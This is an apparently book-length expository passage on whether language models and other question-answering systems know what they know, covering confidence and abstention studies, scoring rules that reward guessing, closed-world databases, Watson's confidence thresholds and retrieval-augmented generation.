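Kadavath and colleagues recognised that a model might learn which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones it can answer itself. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, although training had used only questions without documents. The estimate therefore did not depend on the question alone, but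 an outside observer would also expect the document to help.

Frequent success can also come from guessing rather than knowledge. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four. Its true P(IK) is then about 75%, even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

### Recognising a name

P(IK) was an output that researchers had added, but in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal already in the model. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. People can often work out what one of these patterns stands for.

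Researchers asked small versions of Google's Gemma 2 model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for patterns inside the model that were active on one group and not the other, and found some that worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", a supposed Beatles song.

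Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smallest model decline almost every question in a sample about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Preventing the model from producing the pattern greatly reduced its refusals. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it caused the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

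Removing the pattern is better evidence than strengthening it. Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it by adding an amount about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and such a large change might have effects that the pattern doesn't have in ordinary use. The effects were also weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. But the researchers found the patterns in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, and the same patterns affected refusals in the chat version, so the later training probably used a distinction the model already made. The "unknown" pattern also interfered with recall by weakening the steps that retrieve facts about a name.

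Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Its researchers used circuit tracing, a method that builds a more readable approximation of a model and follows how its internal features strengthen or suppress one another. They found roughly this sequence:

1. A user's question activates features that favour declining, whatever the question is about.
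2. If the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the features that favour declining.
3. The model then gives the answer that its other features supply, in this case basketball.

An invented name, Michael Batkin, didn't trigger the suppression, so the model declined to say which sport he played. When the researchers switched on the "known" features, it said he played chess.

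This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the facts asked for are not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to turn off the refusal, though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. A question about who commanded a minor galley at Lepanto could go wrong in the same way, because "Lepanto" is very familiar whether or not the model has learned the captain's name.

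Unfamiliar names don't always trigger a refusal. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to invent something about it. The benchmark tests models on concepts that don't exist, so any confident account of one must be false. It finds that models respond to these concepts much as they do to rare real ones. One possible reason is that a made-up term often consists of familiar words, as "Turquoise Submarine" does.

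### Raising and lowering confidence

Recognising a name is a crude guide to whether an answer is right. In the Google DeepMind study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models also use a finer measure of confidence to decide when to abstain.

They turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first round, the model had to choose one. Its confidence was the probability it gave to its choice, corrected so that such probabilities matched the share of right answers. The second round used the same questions but added a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and told it that it was better to be safe than sorry.

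OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. It abstained more often on questions where it had been less confident in the first round. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Three alternative explanations, the question's difficulty, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and the question's topic and wording, each had only about a tenth of the effect of confidence.

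A correlation like this doesn't show that confidence causes the abstention. To test causation, the researchers used Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They took 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model was given 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without any intervention, 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting, and 7.0% at the highest. The changes to its internal activity were at most 6% of the size of its normal activity, much smaller than those in the study of names.

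The result depends on how the researchers chose the two groups. They counted the model as confident when its best answer was much more probable than the abstain option. The difference between the groups may therefore be partly a tendency to answer rather than abstain. Strengthening that tendency would reduce abstention even if it had nothing to do with whether the model expected to be right. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it counted the falling probability of the abstain option as part of that shift.

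*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) partly meets this objection. It identifies activity in Gemma 4 31B related to the confidence the model states in words, then removes the part that overlaps with the probabilities of its answers. Pushing what remained towards low confidence still made the model abstain more, while pushing it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

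In the Google DeepMind study, too, stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models analysed, even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities. Stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it is odd that the models seem to rely partly on it when deciding whether to answer.

Even the better signal may not be very good. When researchers raised Gemma's confidence from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. About half of the additional answers were right, so lowering the model's confidence had made it withhold roughly as many right answers as wrong ones. The model did act on its confidence, but that confidence only weakly predicted whether its answers were right.

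The conclusion may not hold for every model either. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The models they analysed had to give a single answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

### Why training leads to guessing

If models contain some signal of what they know, it is puzzling that they still invent answers. OpenAI argues that initial training produces these errors, and that later training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

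The part about initial training compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose that half of a pile of statements come from training text that contains no errors, and the other half are random falsehoods. We can use the model to sort the pile, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. OpenAI proves that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

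2 × (share of the pile it sorts wrongly) − (number of possible true statements ÷ number of possible false ones) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated to the text, and OpenAI argues that it is small after initial training.

Birthdays that never appear in the text are an example. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, ignoring leap years. The model can't do better than chance at sorting true birthdays from false ones, so it gets half of them wrong. If δ is zero, its error rate when it writes birthdays must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, as we would expect from picking dates at random.

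OpenAI also gives a rule for models that have seen some birthdays but not others, as most have. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule is based on a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all. A model that matches the text well will give some probability to statements about these missing birthdays, but it can't tell which of them are true.

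None of this makes errors unavoidable. A model that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be very bad at predicting text, which is what initial training rewards. Developers can teach the model to decline afterwards, but OpenAI thinks they often fail to do so because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose Model A says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and Model B is identical except that it guesses. Some of B's guesses will be right, so B will score higher than A. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

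Asking a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

OpenAI's remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and score answers so that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, it could expect 0.6 points for the same guess. A model with confidence *p* can expect (p − t)/(1 − t) points for answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

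GPT-4o's results in the Google DeepMind study show how much the scoring matters. The table shows the model's scores under OpenAI's rule, in points per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | GPT-4o when it had to answer | GPT-4o when it could abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0 | 63.7 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27.4 | 16.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −45.2 | −10.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −263.0 | −90.6 |

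Abstaining lowers GPT-4o's score by more than half when only accuracy counts, but raises it by 35 points when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 3. GPT-4o was not told about any penalty, however, and only 69.1% of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of 3, answering improves the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right, so GPT-4o would have scored higher by declining every question.

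### Can penalties stop the guessing?

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to judge when to do so. In the invented examples, Systems A and B each got six of ten questions right. At a threshold of 0.75, System A, which is 60% confident in every answer, always abstains and scores zero. System B is at least 80% confident in every answer, so it answers all ten questions and scores 6 − 12 = −6. B has the information it needs to score 6, but it is so overconfident that even its wrong answers exceed the threshold. To follow the rule well, a system needs both discrimination and calibration.

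Developers might improve calibration by using the penalties in training as well as in tests. Kadavath and colleagues found that training with human feedback had made their models look badly calibrated, but a single adjustment to the spread of the probabilities largely fixed this. Errors that a model makes with high confidence are harder to fix. A model that is 95% confident in a false date will give it even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. Liu and colleagues cite work that found such errors consistently across models and tasks, and other work in which reasoning models made their mistakes worse by reflecting on them.

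Like tests, human feedback can reward guessing. Developers commonly train models on human judgments of which answer is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If a model learns to satisfy this preference, new scoring rules for benchmarks would remove only part of its incentive to guess. But developers can produce a model that abstains often even while most benchmarks still reward guessing, as they did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half the questions in the test described earlier.

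Choosing the penalty is also difficult. Someone playing a quiz with friends may want the model's best guess, while a nurse asking about a dose may want an answer only if the model is nearly certain. OpenAI's proposal allows for this by stating the threshold in the question. But it works only if models follow such instructions, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but often too early. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, yet it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same instruction hardly affected Gemma 3 27B at most thresholds, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.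 A model's effective threshold may therefore differ from the one the user states.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) take an approach similar to OpenAI's. Without changing the model, they state the rewards for answering and abstaining in the prompt and add principles that encourage humility. They also attribute confident errors partly to common scoring methods. Because their method relies entirely on instructions, the sensitivity to wording seen in Gemma is a challenge for it.

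### Learners that must admit ignorance

A language model isn't guaranteed to abstain when it should, but some simpler learning systems are. *Knows What It Knows* (Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh, 2008) defines a class of them. For each case, such a learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know". It is given the right answer whenever it says "I don't know", but it may say so only a limited number of times, even if an opponent chooses the cases to make learning as hard as possible. Where the outcomes are partly random, the definition allows a small margin of error and a small chance that the whole guarantee fails.

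In one of their examples, one regular at a bar is an instigator and another is a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there and the peacemaker isn't. The learner doesn't know which regulars these are, and each evening it has to predict from the list of people present whether there will be a fight.

Suppose there are three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal. There are six ways to assign the two roles, and each leads to its own predictions.

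| Instigator | Peacemaker | Ann and Bob present | Ann and Cal present | Only Bob present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | no fight | fight | no fight |
| Ann | Cal | fight | no fight | no fight |
| Bob | Ann | no fight | no fight | fight |
| Bob | Cal | fight | no fight | fight |
| Cal | Ann | no fight | no fight | no fight |
| Cal | Bob | no fight | fight | no fight |

On the first evening, Ann and Bob are there. The six possibilities lead to different predictions, so the learner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which leaves only the two possibilities in which Cal is the peacemaker. The next evening, Ann and Cal are there. Neither remaining possibility would lead to a fight, so the learner can predict no fight with certainty, although it still doesn't know who the instigator is. On the third evening, Bob is there alone. The two possibilities lead to different predictions, so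 the learner again says "I don't know". There is no fight, so Ann must be the instigator, and from then on the learner can predict every evening.

Each "I don't know" rules out at least one possibility but never the true one, so with three regulars the learner can say it at most five times. With *n* regulars the limit is n(n − 1) − 1, which is 379 for 20 regulars. A learner that simply memorised what happened with each combination of people might have to say it more than a million times, because 20 people can form 1,048,576 groups.

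The guarantee depends on conditions that a language model doesn't meet. One is that the learner's list of possibilities must include the truth, and nobody can list all the ways the world might be for a model that answers questions about everything. If Ann and Bob were both instigators, fights on the first and third evenings would leave the learner certain that Bob was the only one. It would confidently predict a quiet evening when Ann is there alone, and it would be wrong, much as the network engineer was when she left a possible fault off her list of states.

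The learner also has to see the outcome after each time it says "I don't know". A chatbot usually isn't told the right answer after it declines, and its weights normally don't change during use anyway. The chatbot also doesn't keep track of every possibility that fits its training text. Training produces one set of weights, although a different set might have fitted the text equally well and given a different date for the skirmish.

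Even a learner that met all these conditions would get little help with isolated facts. In the bar, a few evenings are enough to learn a rule that covers all the others, but birthdays follow no such rule, so knowing Ann's doesn't help the learner work out Bob's. A learner that had to be right whenever it gave a date could give only the birthdays it had been told, and would have to say "I don't know" about everyone else.

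## How do systems that look answers up differ?

A database handles isolated facts such as birthdays well because it keeps each one in a separate record. Software can check whether Ann's birthday is there before it answers, which nobody can do with a language model's weights. How the software should interpret an empty result, though, depends on how complete the records are.

### When a missing record means "no"

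Suppose an airline's table of flights has two rows.

| Flight | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Toronto | Vancouver |
| 118 | Toronto | Boston |

A traveller asks whether an airline flies from Vancouver to Toulouse, and the software finds no such flight in its database. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the assumptions behind two possible answers. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any statement that the software can't prove from the database is false, so it answers "no". Under the *open-world assumption*, the database may lack some true facts, so the software answers "unknown".

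"No" is the sensible answer here, because an airline decides which flights it runs and lists them all. Treating a missing entry as a "no" would be dangerous in a clinic's table of allergies, because a patient with no entry for penicillin may have no allergy to it or may never have been asked.

Reiter favoured the closed-world reading for many databases because the open-world reading is so unhelpful. One of his examples has four teachers and three students. The first teacher teaches students A and B, the second teaches B, the third teaches C, and the fourth teaches nobody. If someone asks which teachers don't teach B, an open-world system can't name any, because the database contains only the pairs where a teacher does teach a student. To get a useful answer, the school would have to record the eight pairs that don't occur as well as the four that do. A closed-world system takes the list of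 teachers and removes those it can show to teach B, which leaves the third and the fourth.

A closed-world system assumes that there are "no gaps in our knowledge". If the school isn't sure whether the first teacher also teaches C, the system will report that he doesn't, with no sign of doubt.

The assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose the airline records that flight 305 goes to Boston or to Denver, without recording which. The database can't prove that the flight goes to Boston, so the closed-world assumption implies that it doesn't. By the same reasoning it doesn't go to Denver either, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this never happens in a consistent database in which each statement makes at most one positive claim. That condition allows "Every flight from Boston to Los Angeles serves a meal" but excludes "Boston or Denver".

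### Knowledge bases that describe their own gaps

People often have the kind of partial information that flight 305 illustrates. In *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases*, Levesque argued that users of an incomplete knowledge base need a language that can refer to both the subject matter and the state of the knowledge base. His later *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) describes a knowledge base by what users can ask it and tell it, rather than by how it stores information. Users can also ask about what the knowledge base knows.

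Suppose a university tells such a system that Ada teaches algebra and that somebody teaches logic. The only lecturers are Ada, Ben and Cora.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does anyone teach logic? | Yes |
| Does Ben teach logic? | Unknown |
| Does the knowledge base know whether Ben teaches logic? | No |
| Is there anyone the knowledge base knows to teach logic? | No |

The first and last answers differ because knowing *that* someone teaches logic isn't the same as knowing *who* does. If K stands for "the knowledge base knows that" and ∃x for "there is someone, x, such that", then K∃x Teaches(x, logic) is true and ∃x K Teaches(x, logic) is false. The system can work this out by considering every situation that fits what it has been told, since each one has someone who teaches logic but no one person teaches it in all of them.

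Computer scientists can ascribe knowledge to a network's processors in a similar way, but an engineer works out from outside what each processor knows. Levesque's knowledge base can itself answer questions about what it knows. If a program can tell that it knows a course is running but not who teaches it, it can ask only for the lecturer's name. However, in a language as rich as the one Levesque used, no procedure can settle every question about what follows from the stored facts.

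Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, studied how an ideally rational agent would reason about its own beliefs, and called the result *autoepistemic logic*. His best-known example is a man's reason for thinking that he has no older brother:

1. If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one.
2. I don't believe that I have one.
3. So I don't have one.

A man can conclude that he has no older brother without being told. He infers it partly from not believing that he has one, and he would have to withdraw the conclusion if he met an older brother he had never heard of. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

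By Moore's definition, such an agent should end up believing exactly the statements that follow from its premises together with "I believe p" for every p it believes and "I don't believe p" for every p it doesn't. The definition is circular, since the full set of beliefs helps to determine itself, and for some premises no set of beliefs satisfies it. An agent whose only premise is "if I don't believe it's raining, then it's raining" can't settle on any beliefs. If it doesn't believe that it's raining, it must conclude that it is, but once it believes this, it no longer has grounds for the belief.

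Autoepistemic logic turns the closed-world assumption into a premise that a designer can adopt for one subject but not another. The airline's system could include "if we flew from Vancouver to Toulouse, I would have a record of it". The clinic's system would leave out the corresponding premise about allergies.

But none of this shows whether the premise is true. A man whose father had a secret earlier family can reason correctly from Moore's premises and still be wrong, and he won't discover the mistake by examining his own beliefs. Levesque's system also "knows" things only in a loose sense, since it would count a mistaken entry of 1517 for the Battle of Lepanto as knowledge. It could detect a conflict if it also held 1571 and a rule that the battle took place in only one year, but it couldn't determine which date was wrong. If 1517 is its only entry, nothing in the store reveals the error.

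### How Watson decided when to answer

IBM's Watson didn't take the text in its store at face value. It treated what it found as evidence and estimated how likely each possible answer was to be right. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Watson analysed the clue and searched its store for similar text. A word from the clue counted for more if it appeared often in one document but rarely in the whole collection.
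2. It drew candidate answers from the results. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare puts the number at about 200, which a quick round of scoring then reduced.
3. It looked for further evidence about the remaining candidates, and hundreds of algorithms scored them. Some checked whether a candidate was the right type of thing, and others whether the dates or places fitted.
4. It multiplied each score by a weight and added the results to get a total, E.
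5. It turned the total into a confidence using the formula 1/(1 + e^−E), and tried to answer if the highest confidence was above a threshold.

With this formula, a total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −1.8 gives 14%. IBM trained the weights on 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues, using candidate answers that it knew to be right or wrong. Watson's confidence therefore summarised how often candidates with similar evidence had turned out to be right. A database that finds a date has no comparable estimate of whether the date is right.

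Watson also combined candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Lincoln", "Abraham Lincoln" and "President Lincoln". Without this step, evidence for the right answer might have been split between several names, much as a language model's probability can be split between "Washington" and "George Washington". Which names to combine had to depend on the clue, because "Lincoln" and "President Lincoln" don't mean the same thing in a question about cars.

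Better evidence improved Watson's confidence estimates as well as its answers. Murdock and Tesauro compared an early version with and without the components that check a candidate answer's type. The version with them got more questions right when it answered everything, and its advantage was larger when each version answered only the 70% of questions it was most confident about. This suggests that checking types also helped Watson choose which questions to leave unanswered.

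The best threshold depends on the rules of the game and the state of play. On an ordinary clue, a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, so answering helps on average when confidence is above 50%. But a contestant who is far behind near the end may have to take a risk that the leader should avoid. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), Watson's threshold shifted during the game. Towards the end, Watson decided whether to buzz by simulating how the rest of the game might go.

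Watson's most famous mistake came in the final round of its first televised game. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle from that war. The answer is Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway airports. Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks. The blog post *Watson's Mistakes* (2015) gives its confidence as 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago.

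Watson treated *Jeopardy!* categories as evidence rather than as strict rules. This made sense because the categories are sometimes puns, and Ferrucci and colleagues note that they can mislead a computer. It is also one reason Toronto could be a candidate answer, which a strict rule would have prevented in this case. People mocked Watson for thinking that the city was in the United States.

The answer looks better as a test of Watson's self-knowledge. A confidence of 14% means an answer should be wrong about six times in seven. Watson would almost certainly have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but contestants can't decline to answer in the final round. They also bet after seeing only the category, so Watson couldn't lower its bet once it had seen the clue and found no good answer. Its monitoring had worked, but under the rules it could act on its low confidence only by adding question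 marks to its answer.

A mistake earlier in the match is more troubling. The clue asked for the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. Watson buzzed in with "leg", but the correct response was that he was *missing* a leg. Since this was an ordinary clue, Watson's confidence must have been above its threshold. It had found evidence connecting Eyser with a leg, and its scoring didn't account for the fact that a leg is not an oddity. A threshold can stop only errors that look doubtful on the evidence, whether or not Searle was right that Watson understood nothing.

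### Deciding whether to search

In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" for a mixed design, in which a generative model is given passages retrieved from a document store and then writes its answer. The model can still ignore the passages or go beyond them. Self-knowledge matters when the system has to decide whether to search, whether the passages it finds are enough, and which to rely on when the passages conflict with what it learned in training.

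The simplest systems search for everything. They don't have to decide whether to search, but they waste time on questions the model could have answered from memory, and irrelevant passages can lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a system gains one point for a right answer and loses c points for each search. If the model has a probability p of being right from memory and q of being right after a search, the system should search when q − p is greater than c. With q at 0.8 and c at 0.05, it should search if p is 0.6 but not if p is 0.95. With these values, a model that is 60% confident in everything would always search. The system needs self-knowledge to estimate p and some knowledge of the store it searches to estimate q.

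The Google DeepMind study of abstention described earlier gives a rough idea of how well a model's confidence might guide the decision to search. A system that searched whenever GPT-4o declined to answer would have searched for about 57 of every 100 questions in that study. GPT-4o got about 34 more questions right when it had to answer, so if its other answers stayed the same, it could have answered about 34 of those 57 correctly without a search. Some of the 34 would have been lucky guesses, because the questions had only four options. The system would also have skipped the search for 13 questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly, over a third of the number it got wrong when it had to answer. Making GPT-4o less cautious would reduce unnecessary searches, but the system would then give more wrong answers without searching.

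A rule to search whenever the model declines to answer would also work very differently from one model to another. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models factual questions without any passages. GPT-4o declined 34.4% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined them all, so under this rule Gemini would have searched every time.

Confidence is a particularly poor guide to facts that change. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) mentions the question of how many food allergens American labels must list. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame was added. A model that learned "eight" from older text might be very confident, and its confidence would have been justified when that text was written. To know that it should search, the model has to recognise that this kind of fact changes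 and that its training text may be out of date. The probability it assigns to "eight" doesn't provide this knowledge of its own history.

The system can also decide to search again after seeing what it has found. Rashtchian and Juan recommend checking whether the passages are sufficient before the model writes anything, and fetching more if they aren't. Liu and colleagues suggest that better metacognition could help systems that carry out long tasks to weigh the effort of searching again against that of changing their approach. A system that has searched five times for the captain of a minor galley at Lepanto might do better to look for a list of the ships than to try a sixth wording of the same query.

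### Judging whether the passages are enough

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a user who says that the "404" error, which a browser shows when it can't find a page, was named after room 404 of a famous laboratory, and asks which laboratory it was. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is highly relevant but useless here, while one that places room 404 at CERN is enough to answer the question.

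Joren and colleagues define a set of passages as *sufficient context* for a question if and only if the information in them makes some answer plausible. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another sentence says that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a passage that wrongly dates the Battle of Lepanto to 1517 is still sufficient for a question about its date.

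This makes it possible to judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, as a working system must. To test whether a model could do this, the researchers had people label whether the passages were sufficient in 115 difficult pairings of questions and passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the labels 93% of the time. A method that checked whether the passages contained the right answer matched them only 81% of the time, even though it had access to that answer.

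The researchers then used Gemini's judgments to sort about 450 to 500 questions from each of three collections. In one collection, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient passages. The researchers asked models to reason before answering, and another model classified each response as right, wrong or a refusal.

With passages, the models generally answered more questions correctly, but they also declined less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because a model that has been given the answer should stop declining. But when the passages were insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions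 without passages, and to 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because questions for which a search finds too little may be harder than average. But even on hard questions, a model that declined whenever it lacked information would not have given so many wrong answers.

One possible explanation is that the passages make a question look familiar. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added information may raise a model's confidence. This would resemble the case where the name Andrej Karpathy turned off Claude's refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. Their experiment measured answers rather than internal activity, so it can't show whether the same mechanism was involved.

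A system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many right answers. The larger models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions, and some were answers the models already knew. In other cases, the passages supplied a fact that the model lacked. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their other roles, so a model that knew the cast of the series could work out the answer.

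That example shows why the third-party label isn't quite what the system needs. The label covers only whether the passages contain the answer, but whether they contain enough for a particular model also depends on that model's own knowledge. Two models could be given the same passages and only one of them should answer.

Joren and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression, a simple formula, to predict errors from a model's rating of its own answer and a smaller model's judgment of whether the passages were sufficient. The system declined to answer when its score fell below a chosen threshold. Watson used the same method to produce its confidence, but combined hundreds of scores instead of two.

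On HotpotQA, another of the collections, the combined score made Gemma's answers more than 10% more accurate than the self-rating alone did, when Gemma answered only the questions it was surest of. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, knowing whether the passages were sufficient didn't help. The researchers also tried training models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may well be different for current ones, but the need to combine the two judgments doesn't depend on the rates.

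Better passages can't remove every error either, because models also gave wrong answers when the passages were sufficient. Sometimes they failed to combine facts from different passages or got the arithmetic wrong. In other cases the passage disagreed with the official answer, so a model that read the passage correctly would have been marked wrong.

### When the passages and the weights disagree

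When a search finds a page that contradicts what a model has learned, the model should sometimes follow the page and sometimes keep its own answer. If it has learned that American labels must list eight allergens and the page gives nine, it should follow the page. If it has learned that the Battle of Lepanto took place in 1571 and the page gives 1517, it should keep its own answer.

Researchers can deliberately create conflicts between a passage and what a model knows. According to Joren and colleagues, Xie and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with a wrong one or had a model write a new passage supporting the wrong name. Other researchers chose questions that a model answered correctly without passages, then looked for changes to the passages that made it answer incorrectly. These tests show whether misleading text can override what a model knows, but a model could pass them by ignoring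 passages. A fair test would also include passages that correct the model. If half of the conflicts came from planted errors and half from genuine updates, a model that always followed the passage and one that never did would each score 50%.

To do better, the system has to compare how reliable its memory is with how reliable the passage is. The table gives two invented cases in which memory and a passage disagree. Their errors are assumed to be independent and never the same.

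| | Memory is right 90% of the time, passages 80% | Memory is right 60% of the time, passages 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that memory is right in this conflict | 64% | 23% |
| Probability that the passage is right | 29% | 62% |
| Probability that both are wrong | 7% | 15% |

In the first column, the probability that memory is right and the passage wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The reverse has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and both are wrong with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Memory is right in 0.18/0.28, or 64%, of the conflicts. The passage is equally reliable in both columns, but the system should keep its own answer in the first and follow the passage in the second. It can't choose correctly in both if its confidence is the same in each.

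Even in the first column, memory is much less reliable than its usual 90%, because the disagreement is evidence that something is wrong. A system that detects the conflict could lower its confidence or look for another source. A second page copied from the first would help little, just as three models trained on the same faulty chronicle would agree on the wrong date.

Sufficiency checks don't help with this decision. By Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage that gives 1517 is as sufficient as one that gives 1571. A system might correctly find that the passage answers the question and then repeat the wrong date with more confidence than if it had not searched.

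### What each design can report

The table compares a store of records (such as a database or knowledge base), a generative model with no store, and a system that combines the two.

| | Store of records | Generative model alone | Retrieval-augmented generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Can list every record | Can't list the facts in its weights | Can list what is in the store, but not what the model adds |
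| Sources | Can keep a source with each record | Can name a source, but may invent it | Can link to the passages it fetched |
| Gaps | Can detect that it has no record | Has to estimate whether it knows | Can detect an empty search, but may miss that its passages are insufficient |
| Errors | Can detect contradictions between records | Can flag answers with low confidence | Can compare its memory with the passages |

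Watson belongs in the first column because its evidence came from stored text. But its trained confidence estimate also let it flag probable errors, which an ordinary database can't do. A designer could add a similar estimate to either of the other designs, as Joren and colleagues did for retrieval-augmented generation.

All three designs can display a source, so the difference in their sources is easy to miss. Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (2021) describes a language model that gives 1891 as the year of Stanford University's founding. The university dates its founding to 1885 and admitted its first students in 1891. If a user asked for the source, the model might name the university's own website, but the user would have no more reason to trust that answer than the date. The article recommends systems that take each part of an answer from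 a particular page and link to it. Readers can then check the page, and they need to, because a system can attach a genuine link to a sentence that the page doesn't support.

A store also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a historian reports that the date of Lepanto is wrong, a clerk can change one record, and the database will give the new date from then on. Stanford HAI argued in 2021 that language models had no comparable way to update or remove a single fact, so developers would have to retrain them at great expense.

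Retrieval-augmented generation provides only part of this benefit. An engineer can replace the page that gives the date as 1517, but if the model also learned 1517 in training, it may still give that date even after retrieving the corrected page. The system's log will record that it fetched the right page, but not whether the answer came from that page.

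## What would a machine have to do to show self-knowledge?

A log of which page a system fetched holds information about the system, but hardly anyone would call that self-knowledge. The least demanding proposal for what would count requires only that a machine work out when to stop thinking and look something up, while the most demanding requires separate machinery inside it that monitors its other processes.

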